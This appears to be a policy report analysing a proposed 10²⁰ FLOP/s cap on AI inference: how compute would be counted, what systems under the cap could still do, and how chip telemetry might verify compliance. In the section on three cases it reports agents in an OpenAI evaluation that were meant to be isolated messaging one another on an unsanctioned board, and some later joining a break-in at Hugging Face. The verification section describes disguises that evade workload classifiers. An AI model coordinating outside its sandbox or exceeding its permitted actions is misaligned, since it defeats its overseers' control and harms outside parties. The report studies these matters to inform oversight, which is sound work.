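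1. The US government asks every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop new training runs that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. It urges other countries to do the same and indicates that it may lift the pause if they refuse.
2. Within about a year, companies have to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Chip makers have to build in controls, so that a tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s needs regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep computing.
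3. The United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members restrict exports of high-end chips to countries that stay outside.
4. Chips report their use directly to the agency, which agrees limits with its members. It can lower them as algorithms improve, or raise them if developers can prove that their systems are safe.

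The opening pause covers only training. A government can stop a few very large training runs by asking a few companies, but a cap on FLOP per second depends on the controls in the chips. The inference cap would therefore probably take effect years after the training cap.

Other proposals mostly limit training or the size of computer clusters. MIRI's draft treaty comes closest to a speed limit, because the 16 H100s it allows outside declared facilities have a combined peak speed of 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1/6,000 of Aguirre's cap. But it sets no fixed speed limit for declared facilities. Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, a plan to put all frontier AI development under a single international body, though he thinks it would take even more political will than his own proposal.

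### What a limit on speed can do

A cap on inference FLOP per second restricts how much work a system can do in a given time, whereas a training cap limits what developers can build. Restricting speed matters because people need time to follow what a system is doing and to stop it. Aguirre asks the reader to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster than you. Even with loyal staff, you would soon be approving decisions you had no time to understand.

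FLOP/s is a poor measure of how fast a single chain of reasoning runs. Aguirre estimates that a model has to write about seven tokens per second to keep up with human thought. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, that takes 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about 1/700 of one H100's peak speed. Anthropic's best public model already writes about 15 times faster than this, and adding chips can't make it much faster, because each token depends on the one before it. Most of a large system's computing power goes into running many chains at once, so a cap in FLOP/s would mainly limit parallel work.

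A cap at 10²⁰ FLOP/s wouldn't rule out the company in Aguirre's example. A worker that thinks a hundred times faster than a person would write 700 tokens per second and use 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If the hardware could produce text that fast, the cap would allow about 700,000 such workers in one system.

A speed limit also doesn't cap the total compute a patient user can apply to a problem, because a system running at half the speed reaches the same answer in twice the time. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a system performs 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in an hour and 8.6 × 10²⁴ in a day, and reaches 10²⁷ after 116 days. Aguirre's limit on total compute is meant to stop it at that point, or sooner if training the model used much of the allowance.

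### Where 10²⁰ comes from

Aguirre chose 10²⁷ FLOP because it was more than anyone had used to train a model by March 2025, and he accepts that a higher or lower number might be better. No known training run has exceeded that limit since. Epoch AI estimates that the largest, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

He doesn't derive the 10²⁰ FLOP/s cap, but it seems to come from an estimate in one of his notes. He estimates that OpenAI's o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each ARC-AGI puzzle, and that a competent person solves one in 10 to 100 seconds. To match that pace, o3 would have needed about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. On this estimate, the cap would have limited the strongest reasoning system of early 2025 to roughly human speed, which is sensible if you worry about people losing track of what AI systems are doing.

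The estimate looks far too high, though. In another note, Aguirre says GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, used 560 trillion FLOP per token. At two FLOP per active parameter, GPT-4 would then have had 280 trillion active parameters. The 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP he cites for its training would have been enough for only 12 billion tokens, but developers train on trillions. The right figure is probably 560 *billion* FLOP per token, which would fit a model with 280 billion active parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens.

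The o3 figure shrinks in much the same way. In ARC Prize's larger test, o3 used 57 million tokens per puzzle. If it had 100 billion active parameters (a guess, as OpenAI hasn't published the number), each puzzle took about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Doing that much computation in 10 to 100 seconds requires 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A cap meant to hold o3 to human speed should therefore have been 100 to 1,000 times lower, at or below the level where Aguirre only asks for reports.

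The gap is smaller, though still large, if the cap refers to the chips' peak speed rather than the operations they actually perform, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

### What a system at the cap could do

About 100,000 H100s running at peak speed reach 10²⁰ FLOP/s. In theory, they could generate 500 million tokens per second with a model of 100 billion active parameters. That is enough for 10 million streams of text at 50 tokens per second each.

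Real systems support far fewer streams, because they also have to process input and because chips run below their peak speed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The chips sold by the end of 2025 have a combined peak of about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP/s at 4-bit precision, some 420 times Aguirre's cap. Together they could generate 20 billion tokens per second if each request had 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, but only 500 million if each had 128,000 input tokens. Dividing by 420 to match the cap gives 48 million and 1.2 million tokens per second, or about 950,000 and 24,000 streams.

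A benchmark of coding agents gives a similar range. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 1.4 simultaneous agents per H200 and 57.5 per GB300. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but better memory. At those rates, the cap would allow about 140,000 agents on H200s, or 380,000 on GB300s if each 4-bit operation counts as one FLOP. A single AI system could still have a workforce many times larger than the research staff of any AI company.

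The inference cap would still allow almost everything that makes inference a problem for training caps. Suppose a user scales up a 100,000-token answer 100,000 times, through longer reasoning, more samples or both. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb implies that this could replace three orders of magnitude of training compute on tasks where answers are easy to check. The scaled-up answer would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which a system at the cap could perform in 20 seconds. If the user spread the work over an hour, the average speed would be 5.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is too low to require reporting.

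OpenAI's search for the Navier–Stokes solution would probably have been legal too. If the earlier guess about the model's size and speed is right, the search's 10,000 agents used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a fifth of the reporting level. If the agents also processed as much input as in Epoch AI's heaviest case, they would have needed chips with a peak speed of about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, just below the cap.

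The cap would hardly slow distillation either. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the teacher in the earlier example could generate all 300 million answers in 100 minutes.

### Compared with the data centres of 2026

The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. This is about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or seven times the cap. The site draws 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion, so a site with computing power equal to the cap would draw about 160 megawatts and cost about $5 billion.

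Very few organisations could break the limit, and they would have to do it deliberately, by running most of a giant data centre as one system. The cap would matter most if AI began to automate AI research, because a company could no longer put all its chips behind one coordinated group of agents working at full speed. The group would have to be several times smaller, and would presumably take longer to get results. The reduction isn't trivial if the danger is the feedback loop that worries MIRI, but a factor of seven is modest compared with the uncertainty about how long such a loop would take.

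The cap would not limit the number of systems. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts shipments of Google's own AI chips from July to September 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents, enough for 20 systems at the cap. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models. Under Aguirre's rule, all of these agents could work at once if they were split among separate systems. The cap's effectiveness therefore depends on how a regulator decides whether two groups of agents are separate systems.

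Ordinary services raise the same question. According to Epoch AI, Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its products in May 2026. Processing every token with a 100-billion-parameter model would take 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A regulator that treated all of Google's services as one system might find that the system exceeded the limit, although each conversation would use less than a millionth of the limit.

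### What a much lower cap would do

Aguirre concedes that a compute limit is blunt and, unless quite low, unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to do serious harm. The next table shows what lower caps would allow. The third column gives the theoretical number of streams at 50 tokens per second with a 100-billion-parameter model, and the last gives the time needed for the 2 × 10²¹ FLOP job described above.

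| Cap, FLOP/s | H100s at peak speed | Streams at once | Time for the large job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 100,000 | 10 million | 20 seconds |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 100,000 | 33 minutes |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 | 1,000 | 2.3 days |
| 10¹⁴ | a tenth of one | 10 | 7.6 months |

To make the job take a year, a regulator would have to set the cap near 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is enough for only six streams. A cap that strict would bar a small office from sharing a chatbot, and a year's delay still might not stop someone with a single dangerous question to answer.

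The effect on everyone else depends on whether the cap applies to each customer or to the hardware. Under a cap of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per customer, someone using a chatbot wouldn't notice a difference, since one stream takes about 10¹³ FLOP/s. A company running thousands of coding agents would have to run fewer or slower ones. If the rough guess above is right, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search would have taken about ten weeks instead of 88 hours.

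A cap of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on each group of connected chips would be much more disruptive. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes at 4-bit precision, and a GB200 has about 186 gigabytes of fast memory, so a provider needs at least three of these chips to hold the model. Their combined peak speed is 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 4-bit operations, which is three times the cap. The provider would have to slow the chips down or switch to a smaller model.

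Small groups of chips are also inefficient. To generate one token, the chips have to read the whole model from memory. On a full rack of 72 GB200s this takes about 0.9 milliseconds, whether the rack is serving one user or several hundred. Epoch AI calculates that, with short requests, the rack's total output keeps rising as it serves more users at once, up to about 870. If a cap broke the rack into small groups, each group would have to store and read its own copy of the model, and each read would serve fewer users. Ordinary customers would pay more for every answer with no gain in safety.

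So a low speed limit per customer or per task seems more workable than one on hardware. It would give people time to react to a large group of agents that is getting out of hand. But to stop someone who needs a single dangerous answer, a regulator would have to limit the total compute for the task, and Aguirre's limit on total compute, 10²⁷ FLOP, is 500,000 times what the large job needs.

### Better chips and algorithms

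A fixed cap on FLOP/s also allows more inference each year. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing power at 8-bit precision grew only 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The ratio of the two growth rates implies that the same number of FLOP/s could run about 1.8 times as many agents at the end of the year as at the start.

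At that pace, a cap on peak chip speed would allow ten times as many agents after about four years, even if the models stayed the same. A cap on the operations that chips actually perform would allow a smaller increase, because some of the improvement comes from chips using more of their peak speed.

Better algorithms loosen both kinds of cap. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen 2.5-fold a year. If this also held for the most capable AI systems, he writes, a computation limit would not be useful for very long. That rate, combined with the improvement in chips, would make a fixed cap about 4.4 times looser each year. To keep the cap's effect constant, the agency Aguirre proposes would have to lower it from 10²⁰ FLOP/s to about 10¹⁸ in three years.

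Total capacity matters too, because the cap applies to each system separately. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The number of systems that could run at the cap would grow just as fast if the cap stayed the same, and much faster if the agency kept lowering it.

Faster chips also let smaller machines reach any given limit, a drawback that Aguirre acknowledges. He equated his reporting level of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The B200 figure is correct only for 4-bit operations, although he wants to standardise on 16-bit ones. A single rack of 72 GB300s now exceeds the level, with a peak of 1.08 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 4-bit operations. If the agency lowered its cap to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to keep up with better algorithms and chips, it would have to watch individual racks. Nvidia had sold about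 21,000 of these racks by the end of 2025.

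## What an inference limit would have to count

How strict a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is depends on which computations a regulator adds together. Aguirre proposes definitions to settle which ones count.

### Tracing an output back to its causes

In the appendixes to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre builds up the count from a single output, such as one answer:

1. Collect every digital computation whose result could have changed the output. This is the output's *compute causal graph*. It covers running the model, preparing the input and the training data, and training the model. If another AI model produced any of the inputs, that model's computations belong to the graph too, and so on backwards until a person has made a significant change.
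2. Add up the computations in the graph of the neural network itself. The sum is its *training compute*.
3. Add up everything in the output's graph, including the training compute of every network involved. The sum is the *output compute*, to which the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP applies.
4. For a series of outputs, divide the compute used to produce the next output by the time since the last one. The result is the *inference compute rate*, to which the limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applies.

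Suppose a user draws 1,000 answers from a model and a program picks one. All 1,000 belong to the graph of the chosen answer, because a change in any of them could have changed the choice. The same applies when thousands of agents search for a proof that a proof checker will accept. A distilled model's count includes its teacher's training compute as well as its own. The definition therefore covers long reasoning, sampling, search and distillation without naming them. It is also meant to err on the side of counting too much, since a regulator would need a clear reason to treat an earlier computation as independent. Aguirre notes that guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, are less precise and count less compute.

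Counting this broadly is a problem for training on web text, because AI models wrote some of it. If a new model's training data included unedited text from two models that each took as much compute to train as Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the new model would reach the limit before its training began. The European Commission exempts public data from its count, and Aguirre's definition would need a similar exemption.

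The rate has a worse problem, because Aguirre describes it in two conflicting ways, as the compute used to produce the next output (as in step 4) and as the rate of change of output compute. Suppose a chatbot reads a report that a different model wrote and replies ten seconds later. The reply's output compute now includes the other model's training, say 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the second description, dividing that by ten seconds gives a rate of 10²⁴ FLOP/s, 10,000 times the cap, even though a few chips produced the reply. A workable rule would count only the operations that chips perform in the interval.

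An inference limit would also need to measure the rate of computation over fixed intervals. If the rate were averaged over the time between outputs, a system could compute for an hour, withhold its answer until a day had passed, and appear to run at one twenty-fourth of its real rate.

### Where a person interrupts the count

Without a stopping point, the count would run back through every AI-assisted document the user had ever read. Stopping at a person makes sense for a rule about losing control, because a person takes time to read and can object. But the word "significant" is hard to apply. Someone who studies an AI system's analysis and then writes a new question has plainly made a significant change, and someone who types "continue" has not. A programmer who corrects one line in 10,000 is harder to classify, because that correction may determine whether the program works.

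A company could also pay people to make small edits. This would be expensive for distillation. Editing the 30 million kept answers in the earlier example would take 500,000 hours at a minute each, and cost $10 million at $20 an hour. A long project run by agents needs far fewer edits. With a model that took as much training as Grok 4, a system running at the full 10²⁰ FLOP/s would use up the rest of its 10²⁷ FLOP in 58 days. An employee who rewrote the agents' notes every eight weeks could arguably reset the count each time.

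A stricter regulator could ask whether the person would have produced the edited text without the AI's version. This test fits the idea of a causal graph better, but the regulator would then hardly ever stop counting.

Aguirre also exempts discarded trials. If a developer trains several models and a person rejects all but one, the rejected models don't count. This seems inconsistent with the causal graph, since a better result in a rejected trial would have changed the choice. A developer could legally train ten models with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, five times the limit in total, and have a person pick the best one. If a program made the choice, all ten would count, but the developer could avoid this by having an employee click to confirm the program's ranking.

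As written, the exception covers trained models. If a regulator extended it to answers, having a person pick the best of 1,000 drafts would cut the official compute a thousandfold, and the limit would no longer restrain repeated sampling. The European guidelines count the compute used to generate data even if the developer discards the data. That seems the better rule for both models and answers because nobody has to work out whether a human choice was genuine, although it also counts compute used on honest failures.

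### Totals, rates and the weight of training

Output compute is also a poor measure of how much inference improves performance. In Ord's example, the 5-million-token answer raises output compute by less than one part in a million, yet by Ord's rule the model performs like one trained with 600 times as much compute. By the earlier rough guess, even OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search would add only 6% to a total of 10²⁴.

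Training makes up most of the sum of training and inference compute, so extra inference barely changes the total, even though in Ord's rule it multiplies the effect of training. A limit on the sum would therefore do little more than cap training, and inference needs a separate limit.

If a regulator allowed 10²⁰ FLOP of inference per task, a model with 100 billion active parameters could write 500 million tokens per task. If 10,000 agents shared the work at 100 tokens per second each, they would finish in about eight minutes, too fast for the people defending a computer network to follow.

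If the regulator replaces the total limit with a rate limit of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the agents have to work at a twentieth of their former speed, so the defenders have almost three hours instead of eight minutes. But the agents can keep running, and after a month they will have written 130 billion tokens, 260 times what the total limit would have allowed. A regulator worried about both fast and slow attacks therefore needs the rate limit to slow the agents and the total limit to stop them.

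A limit on the total inference compute used for a task is harder to define than a limit on the rate. To enforce a rate limit, a regulator has to know which processes are working together now. To enforce a limit on the total, the regulator also has to know when the task began. Otherwise, a user can avoid the limit by opening a "new" task with the notes from the old one.

### Whose computation to add up

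A limit also needs a unit, meaning the thing whose FLOP the regulator adds up. The table lists seven possibilities.

| Limit applies to | What it lets through | Harmless use it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | An agent that calls the model thousands of times | A single long proof or report |
| One task | A job split into parts that look unrelated | Rewriting a bank's old software |
| One user | A person with many accounts | A university that shares one account |
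| One running copy | Any number of copies working together | Almost nothing |
| One model, across all customers | A team of agents that uses several models | A popular chatbot |
| One company | A group that rents from several providers | A cloud provider with unrelated customers |
| One cluster | Clusters that exchange results over the internet | A data centre that serves unrelated customers |

It isn't clear what counts as one running copy of a model, though a copy seems like the natural counterpart of a person. A provider loads a model's parameters onto a rack of chips once and uses them for hundreds of conversations at the same time, so the copy could be the rack or each conversation. An agent can also start other agents and collect their results. A commenter on *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, an Alignment Forum post, considers limiting parallel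 compute to one copy but wonders whether that concept will still make sense in the future.

Clusters are easier to identify, and they suit a training cap because training a large model requires very fast connections between chips. Aguirre suggests that chips could carry a list of the other chips they may connect to, which would limit cluster size and could also serve as a speed limit. But agents cooperate by exchanging text, and a page of text is a few kilobytes, so two groups in different countries could work together over an ordinary internet connection.

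A company is the right unit for some purposes. The same Alignment Forum post measures how much AI speeds up research by how much faster an AI company's employees would have to work to match the benefit of AI, if the company could spend as much on inference as on salaries. The company's total inference matters to the risk from automated AI research, however the company divides it among tasks, but it is almost irrelevant to the risk of a cyberattack or a dangerous experiment.

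### Three cases

The choice of unit matters a great deal in practice, as three cases illustrate. The first is a hypothetical chat service on one cluster whose billion users each get ten 500-token answers a day. The second is a search that Anthropic announced in September 2026, in which about 950 Claude agents went through DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. The third is OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation of July 2026. METR reported that August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board.

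None of the companies has published the FLOP involved. The next table assumes 100 billion active parameters and 100 tokens per second for every agent or conversation while it is writing, and leaves out the text the models read. It also assumes all the agents in each group ran at once.

| FLOP/s added up over | Chat service | DNA search | OpenAI's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation or agent | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹³ |
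| One task | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹³ as planned, up to 2.4 × 10¹⁶ in fact |
| One user | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| One model, company or cluster | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ or more | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ or more | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ or more |

A limit per agent treats all three cases alike. Under a limit per cluster, the chat service looks about 600 times more worrying than the DNA search, although no user gets more than a short answer. Aguirre's definitions conflict on how to count the chat service. One uses the causal graph, where one user's conversation normally has no effect on another's, so each conversation has its own small rate. But Aguirre also suggests approximating the rate of a steadily running model by the total speed of its cluster, which would put the whole service above the reporting threshold.

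Counting compute by task separates the cases sensibly. Under a limit of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per task, the chat service could carry on as before, and the DNA search would have taken 40 hours instead of 21, a minor delay for a biologist. The search used about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, so an allowance of 10²⁰ FLOP per task would have stopped it after about an hour and a half. A regulator that set the total that low would need a way to grant exceptions for science.

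The DNA search also shows how much can depend on the human cut-off. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen and thinks people may have guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If the agents worked alone, all 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP count toward the result. If scientists made significant changes along the way, only the computation since the last change might count. Outsiders disagree about how much guidance there was, even though Anthropic announced the search publicly.

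In OpenAI's evaluation, the unit to be counted changed while the agents were running. The evaluation was planned as about 1,200 tasks, each with its own causal graph. Once an agent read a post on the message board, its graph included the computations of the agent that wrote the post and of every agent whose posts the writer had read. A post of a few words could therefore join hundreds of graphs. About 700 of the agents later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

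Aguirre asks for a clear reason before anyone treats two computations as independent. OpenAI thought it had one, because it had set the agents up to be isolated, but it was wrong. A regulator could instead add up everything one operator runs for one customer by default, unless the operator can show that the parts can't communicate. The operator of an ordinary chat service could easily show this. An operator whose agents have web access might not be able to, since the agents can leave messages for one another on public pages.

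### What counts as a FLOP

The regulator also has to decide how to count operations done at different numerical precisions. Chips can perform the same multiplication with 16-bit numbers or, faster and less exactly, with 4-bit numbers. A model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token either way. If the rule scales operations by their number of bits, a 4-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 16-bit one, and a user who switches to 4-bit can generate four times as many tokens under the same cap. The answers may be slightly worse, but usually not in proportion. Counting raw operations, as the European Commission does, avoids this loophole.

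A chip running inference can do far less computation than its peak speed allows. A model with 30 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers fills 60 gigabytes. An H100 reads memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, so it takes 18 milliseconds to read the parameters for each token. A single user therefore gets about 56 tokens per second, which uses 3.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 0.3% of the chip's peak. If 100 people share the chip, it runs at roughly a third of its peak.

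A cap on peak speed treats these two situations as identical. Under a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the chat service in the example would be over the limit only if its chips ran at less than 12% of peak on average. A cap on operations performed is fairer, but the count would have to come from the owner's software, whereas anyone who can count the chips can work out their peak speed.

Stored results complicate the count further. When a model reads a document, the software can keep the intermediate results and reuse them for later questions. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions about a document of 100,000 tokens and each gets a 500-token answer. Answering them takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if the model processes the document afresh each time, but about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP if it processes the document once and the software stores the results. A meter on the chips would show the smaller figure. Aguirre's definition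 includes the stored computations in each answer's output compute, so adding up the 1,000 answers counts the same work 1,000 times. The meter is the better guide for a limit on inference, but using it would give users an incentive to store as much as possible.

Tokens would be simpler to count than FLOP. Providers already bill by the token, and the count doesn't depend on the chip, the precision or what the software has stored. Aguirre lists time, FLOP and possibly tokens as ways to meter a licence to run a model. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions token taxes among the commonly discussed ways to slow AI down.

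But a token limit would favour large models, because a model with a trillion active parameters uses ten times as much compute per token as one with 100 billion. Developers could also get around the limit by adopting a vocabulary of longer tokens, or by building models that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers and write less of it down. Researchers call such reasoning "neuralese". A token limit would encourage it, although Dean and Larsen give avoiding it as an example of a safeguard. Multiplying the number of tokens by twice the number of active parameters gives an estimate of compute that removes the advantage of large models. The regulator could calculate this from billing records, so it is probably the best practical estimate for today's models.

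### Sorting compute by purpose

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, instead sort computation by its purpose. They want to restrict the compute that AI companies use to improve AI, and they set three conditions for defining what counts. Cutting the compute that counts should slow progress substantially. It should still do so when companies relabel their work to avoid the limit. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

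Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three conditions, but Westover and Sheffield prefer to exempt some work, including narrowly defined safety research and product development. The exemptions let companies put their remaining compute into safety and let outsiders keep their access to the models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. If the definition proves too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exemptions for safety and product work.

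They would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI, and they treat anything that takes little compute as negligible. They don't claim to identify which activities really improve AI, because they think the boundaries are too fuzzy.

Dean and Larsen's plan to limit research compute uses a similar distinction. They measure compute in hours of chip time, converted to a common unit such as H100 hours, so a chip's time counts whether it is calculating or waiting for memory. For each research job, the company would also record which agent started it and which jobs and agents it started. These records would show that 950 agents belonged to one project, but they would not have shown the messages between OpenAI's agents, which no job had launched.

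A definition by purpose avoids several of the problems with Aguirre's. The unit is the company, so nobody has to decide whether two conversations are part of the same system. Failed experiments count as research no matter who rejected them. The chat service is exempt, except for conversations the company later trains on, which use 2% of all compute in Dean and Larsen's example. Companies can also start keeping such accounts before there is a treaty. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already proposes publishing how the company allocates its compute and gives a first snapshot.

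Classifying the other two cases takes judgement. The DNA search was biology, but Anthropic might learn from it how to coordinate hundreds of agents, and training on the transcripts would turn it into capabilities research. OpenAI's evaluation could be safety work if it informed a release decision, or capabilities work if its results guided the next round of training. It might well do both, in which case Dean and Larsen would count it. A regulator could not have learned from either label that the agents were attacking another company.

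Dean and Larsen estimate that limiting capabilities work to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to establish a more durable agreement, such as MIRI's. Their limit exempts customers, so it also wouldn't stop a customer from using 10²⁰ FLOP to look for a way into a hospital's network.

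## Whether an inference limit could be verified

An inspector can count the chips at a large site fairly reliably. Telling what kind of work the chips are doing is harder, though laboratory tests have gone well. Measuring how much computation went into one system's output is harder still, and nobody can yet do it without the operator's cooperation. An inference cap depends on that last measurement far more than a training cap does.

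### Counting chips

Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, points out that one H100 uses about as much power as an average home. A site with 100,000 of them therefore uses as much electricity as a small city and is hard to hide. According to MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sites of that size would likely be easy to find, and sites with 10,000 chips fairly easy. It is unclear how easily sites with 1,000 chips could be found, and those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

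Power use can show that a site exists but not exactly what is inside, so the draft adds a register. Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100s and register its location, chip types, serial numbers and connections. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. Inspectors could check the chips' serial numbers against the register, and cameras could show whether anyone had removed a chip between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency already runs more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites for a similar purpose.

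New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and Scher thinks only about three factories make the main processors for AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. The main gap is chips sold before tracking begins, which governments would have to find through sales records, whistleblowers and interviews with technicians.

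### Why inference is harder to find than training

MIRI set its limit of 16 unmonitored H100s with training in mind. That many chips, running at 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, would take about 730 days to reach the training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, longer than most violators would wait.

The same chips would be useful for inference almost at once. In Ord's example of heavy inference, a model with about 91 billion parameters generates 5 million tokens per answer. Sixteen H100s could produce about 1.1 million such answers in 730 days, or about one a minute. They would need 35 hours for the 2 × 10²¹ FLOP job discussed earlier, which might replace three orders of magnitude of training compute on easily checked tasks. Chips usually run well below these speeds when generating text, but even at a tenth of the speed the job would take about two weeks.

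For this job to take two years as well, the treaty's limit would have to be 500 times lower, at about a thirtieth of an H100, which is less computing power than many gaming graphics cards have.

Inference is also easier than training to spread over many sites. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates about as large as the model, which is 200 gigabytes for 100 billion parameters at 16-bit precision. Someone drawing thousands of independent samples can divide them among small sites that never communicate with each other, then collect a few kilobytes of text from each. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think cloud providers could probably detect customers who split up a workload to avoid regulation. However, providers would have less evidence linking independent requests, and no evidence of work done on chips outside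 the cloud.

Some inference doesn't need a data centre. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that distillation produces models small enough to run on private hardware, where central oversight is limited. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the further example of networks such as Petals, which can split a single request among machines owned by different people. A companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), cites the sceptic Mueller, who argues that governing AI compute in general would require total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best.

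Scher and Thiergart accept that monitoring inference is difficult, because inspectors have to know about every running copy of a model. They suggest securing the model's parameters so that they can't leave a data centre, and monitoring it closely. This could work for a new model that its developer keeps private, but not for the many capable models that people have already downloaded.

### Telling training from ordinary use

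Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can try to find out what the chips are doing by looking for the physical traces that training leaves. A chip that generates text mainly stores the model's parameters and the text so far, while a common training method also requires storing several running values for each parameter. That raises the memory needed from about 2 bytes per parameter to 16, or from 200 gigabytes to 1.6 terabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. Training also uses about three times as much computation per token as generating text, and it periodically pauses to update the parameters.

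Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip and trained a classifier to recognise training. It was right 98.2% of the time, catching 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others. They then tested 20 families of disguises, each time with a classifier that had not seen the disguise. It still caught most of them, but detection fell to 43% for the hardest.

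A false-alarm rate of 3% is a problem when violations are rare. If a data centre runs 1,000 jobs a day and one is hidden training, the classifier would probably catch it but would also flag about 30 innocent jobs, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real. Inspectors would need an easy way to check each flagged job.

These readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so they are unreliable unless the chip protects them from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around a chip's power cable. From five seconds of current, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, mostly because power drops briefly when training updates the parameters. Disguising the training made it 28% to 69% slower. One disguise still evaded the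 classifier in 12% to 52% of cases, depending on the model, until the researchers added a rule to detect the drop. The inspector needs physical access to the hardware, and the researchers tested only one H200.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, rather than teaching a classifier to recognise training. This monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

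At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. A real system could combine readings from many chips before raising an alarm, but nobody has tested how well this would work. Kimpson used one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters. The method also depends on a reference recording, and an operator who corrupts it can hide training without setting off any alarms. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores a third source of evidence for cases where an inspector trusts neither the chip nor its host computer. Small test programs measure delays in calculation and memory, which change when the chip is busy with something else.

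False alarms could also endanger a treaty politically. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation, but that monitoring would stop deterring anyone if they routinely accepted faults as an excuse. It proposes identifying the common causes of false alarms in advance and agreeing on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, that ends in a finding of either error or cheating.

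### Why reinforcement learning looks like customer service

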